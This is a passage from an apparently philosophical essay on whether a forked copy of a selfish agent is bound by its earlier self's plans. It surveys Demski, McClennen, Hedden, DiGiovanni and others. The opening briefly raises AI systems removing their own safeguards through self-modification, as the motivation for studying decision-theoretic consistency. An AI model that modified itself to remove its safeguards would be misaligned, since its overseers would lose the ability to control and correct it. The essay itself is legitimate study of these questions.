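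Demski and colleagues take a stricter view of agents that want to change how they decide. They call a decision theory "in some sense inconsistent" if it recommends switching to a different one. They study when this doesn't happen, mainly because people who build a safe AI system want it to have no reason to remove its own safeguards. They prove that a UDT agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves the same way outwardly without it, so the two have the same utility.

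The proof uses a single utility function to choose everything the agent will ever do. A selfish agent about to fork can't choose this way, because A will follow its own preferences when deciding whether to share the pot. If the lock is free, the pot is divided the same way whether A shares voluntarily or the lock makes it share, but the agent can count on that division only with the lock. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a selfish agent will be content to leave its copies unbound.

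The framework also doesn't determine whether wanting to change A means wanting to change oneself. Demski and colleagues say that one agent at one moment trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance, and they apply this to people and AI systems as well as to one agent at two times. A person who wants to modify a machine isn't inconsistent for that reason. Distrust counts as self-distrust only when both moments belong to the same agent over time, which they define as a collection of moments that "we group together into a single identity". The agent before the fork doesn't trust A with the pot, but it is up to us whether to group the two together.

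## Must a copy answer to its earlier self's plans?

Suppose we treat the agent before the fork and copy A as one agent. A then fails the outcome test, and if it keeps the whole pot, it fails the plan test too. But these failures are defects only if A had a reason to carry out the earlier plan, and it isn't obvious what that reason could be. A holds 100 units, wants them, and has made no promises since it woke up.

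### Settling the matter by negotiation

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Dai's 2023 post, thought the conflict between copies was a defect and compared it to hyperbolic discounting. In her view, it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so not doing so is irrational. She allowed that such conflicts might be part of human psychology, but thought rational agents should be able to resolve them by internal negotiation and end up as one coherent agent.

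These two claims are about different agents. If anyone failed to make a commitment, it was the agent before the fork. But the negotiation would have to include A, and A needs a reason to negotiate.

People who discount hyperbolically often have one. A man who keeps putting off saving for retirement will face the same choice next month, and he would like his later self to save. He could gain from an arrangement under which he saves every month, including this one. Copies could be in a similar position. Suppose B will control a second pot of 100 units next week and will share it only if A shares this one. If each copy uses up its units within the week, A gets a utility of 7.07 in each of the two weeks if it shares, compared with 10 this week and nothing next week if it doesn't.

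In the running example, though, there is only one pot, and B has nothing to offer. Kosoy sketched a kind of bargaining in which each agent starts by demanding the most it could get, then gradually asks for less, until some group can guarantee what its members demand. A can guarantee itself 100 units on its own, so it never has to ask for less. The copies would reach a deal only if they negotiated before learning which of them was A, as Ruth and Omar did before their coin toss.

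### Keeping a resolution

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that adopting a plan can give someone a reason to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with David Gauthier and Michael Bratman, who also held that rational people sometimes stick to a plan even when another act would suit their current preferences at least as well.

Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* illustrates McClennen's view with a woman called Irene. She wants to diet but expects to give up when the time comes, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. The top half of the table shows how much she likes each result at the two times. The bottom half shows the same for the pot, assuming the agent could have bought a lock for 10 units.

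| | Keeps to the plan freely | Is forced to | Abandons the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene, when planning | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene, when dieting | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| The agent before the fork | 7.07 | 6.71 | 5 |
| Copy A | 7.07 | 6.71 | 10 |

When the time comes, Irene would most like to eat. But she knows she escaped the wire only because she resolved to diet, and she prefers dieting to the wire both when she makes the resolution and when she has to keep it. McClennen thinks this gives her a reason to keep it. By the same reasoning, if the agent could have bought the lock before the fork but trusted A instead, A has a reason to share, because it prefers the 50 units it gets by sharing freely to the 45 it would get if the lock forced it to share.

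If there was no lock to buy, the middle column does not apply, and the only alternative to a resolution was that A would keep everything. A prefers that outcome, so the resolution fails McClennen's condition that both the earlier and the later self gain from it.

Gauthier's rule gives the same result. He thought that someone who has given an assurance is free to do as she likes if honouring it would leave her worse off than if she had never given it. Without a lock, A gets 7.07 by sharing and would have got 10 if nobody had resolved anything, so it is free to keep the pot. On both theories, what A should do depends on what the earlier agent could have done to it.

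*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) doubts that McClennen's argument works even when both selves would gain. Its example is someone who plans to watch one episode of a television show during a coffee break, then wants to watch another. McClennen treats the planner and the viewer as partners. But if they are separate agents, the viewer never made the resolution or gave any assurance, because she wasn't there when the planner resolved to stop. She is like a farmer who takes a break from harvesting and returns to find that his neighbour has finished the field in the hope of getting help in return. Returning the help might be nice, but a farmer who cares only about his own harvest has no reason to do it.

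If the planner and the viewer are instead one agent, she has changed her mind, and people don't normally have to act on preferences they have given up. McClennen needs the viewer to be close enough to the planner for the resolution to be her own, but not so close that her new preferences replace the old ones. The paper says it is unclear how both could be true.

B isn't A's partner in the plan, because a partner has to contribute something, and B has contributed nothing and only stands to receive 50 units. A copy may still seem closer to a partnership than the viewer does, because A remembers making the plan as its own, and B is still there and still wants the units.

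Temptation also passes, whereas A's change of preference lasts. By the evening, the viewer wishes she had stopped after one episode. Bratman thinks rational planners take such regret into account, and that we should usually keep to a plan if we will later regret dropping it. A won't regret keeping the pot. Kosoy's comparison with hyperbolic discounting seems weakest here, because someone who gives in to a small, early reward often goes back to wishing he had waited. One could say that he wanted the larger reward all along and was briefly confused, but there is no similar reason to think A is confused.

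McClennen also allowed that someone might consider what she would have resolved to do if she had thought about it. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter of the same book, Piper connects this idea with separating resolute choice from its practical benefits, which would make resolute choice something like what Kant called a law of rationality. Such a law might apply to A whether or not there was a lock, but one couldn't defend it to a selfish copy by pointing out what the copy stands to gain.

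### Rationality at a single time

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, rejects the idea that people must make their attitudes fit with the ones they had earlier. A time slice is a person at one time, and his view has two parts:

- **Synchronicity:** What attitudes you ought to have at a time doesn't directly depend on your attitudes at other times.
- **Impartiality:** Your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

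In one of his arguments, a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she is one of them, both or neither. If the duplicate in Los Angeles then learns something new, we can work out what she should believe from her evidence alone, without knowing whether she is the woman from New York.

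The usual rule for revising beliefs, called conditionalization, does require this. Under this rule, your new probabilities must match your previous ones, conditional on what you have just learned. If the duplicate isn't the woman from New York, she has no previous probabilities, so she may start from any reasonable ones. Hedden thinks this is absurd and concludes that the rules of rationality shouldn't mention personal identity.

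He also argues that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's present perspective. He borrows a story in which a coin toss decides whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. Anyone who comes by sea has that memory replaced on arrival with a false memory of the mountains. A traveller who comes by the mountains is sure of her route while she is on it. Once she arrives, she should be only 50% sure, since she would remember mountains either way. Her earlier certainty was justified, but she no longer has the evidence for it.

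Opponents reply that people who ignore their earlier attitudes can end up losing money whatever happens. Hedden gives an example, restated here in terms of the weather. In the morning, a woman thinks there is an even chance of clouds at noon, and a 75% chance of rain later if there are clouds. But if she sees clouds, she will put the chance of rain at only 65%. A bookmaker offers her the following bets, in dollars.

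| | Clouds, then rain | Clouds, no rain | No clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning bets | +30 | −70 | −5 |
| Noon bet | −35 | +65 | Not offered |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each bet is exactly fair by her own probabilities when she gets the offer, so she will accept if the bookmaker adds a cent. She then loses nearly $5 whatever the weather.

Hedden compares the woman's morning and noon selves to the two prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma, as Dougherty did in the case of the patient and her pills. Most people don't think that either prisoner, or the pair, is irrational, and Hedden thinks we should say the same about the woman. He holds that because no single self controls the whole sequence of acts, we can't say that she ought or ought not to perform it. He argues that anyone who assumes one person's selves must avoid losses that two people needn't avoid is assuming what the argument was meant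 to prove.

The prisoners don't care about each other, though, while most people care about their future selves. Hedden answers that if you ought to care about your later selves, your current preferences should reflect this, and you don't need a separate rule against predictable losses. Similarly, if A ought to care about B, then A's fault is its selfishness, which would be just as wrong if the earlier agent had never made a plan.

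### Intending and binding

Hedden's paper is about belief. DiGiovanni applies Hedden's view to choices, calling a person's earlier self "0-you" and their later self "1-you". On this view, what is rational for 1-you depends on 0-you only in the way it depends on any other agent 1-you might need to coordinate with.

DiGiovanni's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A reliable predictor shows you two boxes. One contains a small sum, and the other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to leave the small sum behind. Beforehand, you would like to be someone who leaves the small sum, but once you can see the million, you do better by taking both boxes.

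If 0-you can really bind 1-you to leaving the small sum, 0-you should. But DiGiovanni distinguishes binding 1-you from merely intending to leave the sum. An intention doesn't oblige your later self, just as declaring support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. DiGiovanni worries that people who think they have committed themselves may never get the benefits of commitment, because they could still have decided otherwise.

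This may seem too strict, since we follow through on intentions all the time. DiGiovanni replies that usually either we have learned nothing relevant since forming the intention, or the intention settled what we would do and left nothing to decide. We also often get our later selves to do unwelcome things. But by the time someone has dragged herself to the gym, she would rather exercise than go home, and someone who promised to keep a secret usually has a conscience that makes her not want to tell it. In these cases, the later self prefers to do what the earlier one planned. A copy with a conscience might also want to share the pot, but the copies in the running example care only about how many units they get.

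Another objection is that 1-you has the same values as 0-you, and both would like the million. DiGiovanni agrees, but points out that 1-you can already see what is in the box and can't make the money more likely to be there. Leaving the small sum is the best policy only for someone who doesn't yet know what is in the box. In the fork, A also knows who holds the pot, but it doesn't even share its earlier self's values, because it no longer wants B to have any of the money.

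An agent that would pay for a lock but won't freely do what the lock would make it do is still odd. Carlsmith raised this about a man stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she predicts that he will pay her in the city. If he would gladly have rigged up a bomb to blow off his arm unless he paid, why doesn't he just pay without the bomb? Suppose that once you are safe, the driver, who is too frail to hurt anyone, demands that your mother burn $5. DiGiovanni compares Carlsmith's question to asking why your mother, who values your life as much as you do, doesn't burn the money. She is glad that you are alive, but burning it would do nothing to bring that about.

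DiGiovanni grants that 0-you might benefit if 1-you believed in sticking to plans. An agent about to fork could therefore have a good reason to convince itself of McClennen's theory, even if the theory is false.

Being able to bind oneself isn't always good, either. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz uses a form of causal decision theory to analyse a game with a predictor, a coin and two rounds of choices. If an agent has to choose a plan for both rounds at the start, the only plan it can rationally settle on is worth $75 on average. If it makes each choice as it comes, it can get $125, because the predictor gives better options to an agent that decides this way. The agent's desires stay the same throughout, and it learns nothing new about the world between the rounds. Schwarz calls such situations unusual, and the fork is the reverse case, because the earlier agent would gain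 from controlling A's choice. But the game is a reason to doubt that a plan worth adopting is always worth carrying out.

### One person who changes her mind

Kosoy and McClennen think that an earlier and a later self should act together, while Hedden and DiGiovanni think that each decides for itself. They mainly disagree about whether the two selves count as one agent for the purposes of rationality. Gold, writing about willpower, suggests that a person can be both a series of short-lived agents and a team made up of them, and can resist temptation by asking what the team should do. A could ask this too, and the answer would be to share, but forking doesn't make A think as a member of the team.

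Cases involving only one person may help, because the person's identity isn't in doubt, and some of them count against the time-slice view. Hedden imagines Frank, a physicist who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but a group of physicists who hold the same range of views doesn't. Hedden says this is because the physicists have different evidence from one another, while Frank's evidence stays the same all day. He thinks any body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so Frank can't be rational at both breakfast and lunch.

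This is harder to say about preferences, because evidence alone doesn't seem to tell us whether to prefer the beach or the mountains. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, describes a game show with a skiing holiday in box A and a beach holiday in box B. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. A moment later you prefer skiing, so you take box A without the voucher. Each choice made sense when you made it, but together they look foolish, because you could have had both the skiing holiday and the $50.

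In a second version, you know which holiday you want, but the host has rolled a die to decide which box contains it. You put the voucher in the likelier box, learn that you guessed wrong, and take the other box. You lose the same $50, but you don't look foolish.

Doody's explanation is that you could have hidden your change of heart in the first game by taking the beach holiday, but you couldn't have hidden your bad luck in the second. People want to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves, because others prefer predictable teammates. This gives them a reason to look consistent, but that reason depends on what they want at the time. A could tell such a story if it shared the pot, but sharing would be worthwhile only if A valued the story at more than 2.93, the difference between 10 and 7.07.

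Hedden also mentions a weaker rule, that you shouldn't at any time be disposed to abandon your present beliefs for others without new evidence. It concerns only a person's state at one moment, so it fits the time-slice view. If we extended it to preferences, the agent before the fork would violate it, because that agent is disposed to stop caring about one of its copies. A would violate it only if A might fork again.

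Other ordinary cases count against the idea that plans have authority. Pettigrew imagines that the woman who once wanted to be a musician gets two offers on the same day, one to join a new band and one to study physics. Few people would say she owes it to her younger self to join the band. In an example from the 2017 paper on temptation, a woman resolves not to have an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her resolution was well informed, but her later preference may be a better guide to what she cares about.

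Most people would still tell the man who puts off saving to keep to his plan. He seems to differ from these two women because he keeps wanting a decent retirement while he spends the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia says its discussion of such problems is mainly about people with large ongoing concerns, and that someone too fragmented over time to have such concerns may be unable to avoid inconsistency. A has dropped the earlier agent's concern for B, so it is more like the former musician than like the man who wants to save.

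If the time-slice view is right, A's relation to the earlier agent is like anyone's relation to a past self whose decision they now disagree with. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to charity, knowing that once he retires he will want his children to have the money. He may have good reason to sign and, after he retires, good reason to wish he hadn't. Forking adds a second person with the same memories, but not a new kind of conflict.

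### What could give the earlier agent authority over A?

If the time-slice view is wrong, something must give the earlier agent's plans authority over A that a stranger's plans wouldn't have. A selfish agent already needs some relation, such as having the same body or continuous memory and character, to determine which future people to care about. Perhaps the same relation determines which future people must follow its plans.

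If the relation holds between the earlier agent and both copies, as continuity of memory does, then the agent planned for them to share, and the plan binds both. It requires nothing of B in the running example, but if B had ended up with the pot, B would have had to give half to A. If the relation holds only for A, the selfish agent wanted A to keep everything, so A obeys the plan by doing what it wants. If the relation holds only for B, the agent wanted B to have everything, but its plans don't bind A. So A does wrong by keeping the pot only if the relation holds for both copies.

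That rules out anything only one person can have, such as the original body. Continuity of memory and character is the obvious candidate, but Hedden raises two problems with treating it as what makes earlier beliefs binding, and both seem to apply to plans. The first is that continuity comes in degrees, so a plan's authority should presumably fade as a copy changes, and it is hard to say how fast. The second, more serious problem is that it isn't clear why continuity with a past person should by itself give her attitudes any authority over yours.

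A may have a moral reason to share the pot, since A received it from the earlier agent on those terms. But that reason wouldn't depend on A and the earlier agent being one agent, because a son who inherits his father's money could be under the same obligation.

### Giving the earlier agent some weight

An earlier self's wishes might also count for something without being decisive. Pettigrew proposes that when our values change over time, we should choose using a weighted average of our different selves' utilities. A person could then give some weight to her past and future values as well as her present ones.

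Suppose A gives its earlier self's utilities a weight of v and its own a weight of 1 − v. A and its earlier self both assign sharing a utility of 7.07, so sharing is worth 7.07 to A whatever v is. Keeping everything is worth 5v + 10(1 − v), or 10 − 5v. A therefore shares only if v is more than about 0.59, which means giving its earlier self's utilities more weight than its own.

If A can divide the pot however it likes, smaller weights also make a difference. With equal weights, A values keeping a units at

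½√a + ½ × ½(√a + √(100 − a)) = ¾√a + ¼√(100 − a),

which is largest when a is 90. A would then give B 10 units, and B would do the same for A if it held the pot. The earlier agent values that division at 6.32, which is better than the 5 it gets if A keeps everything, but still less than 7.07. It would therefore still want a lock, but it would pay only up to 20 units for one, instead of nearly 50.

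But someone has to choose the weights, and A's present preferences give the earlier agent none. The paper on temptation argues that pursuing one's own ends well can't require serving preferences one doesn't care about. Any requirement to do so must come from some other part of rationality, or from morality.
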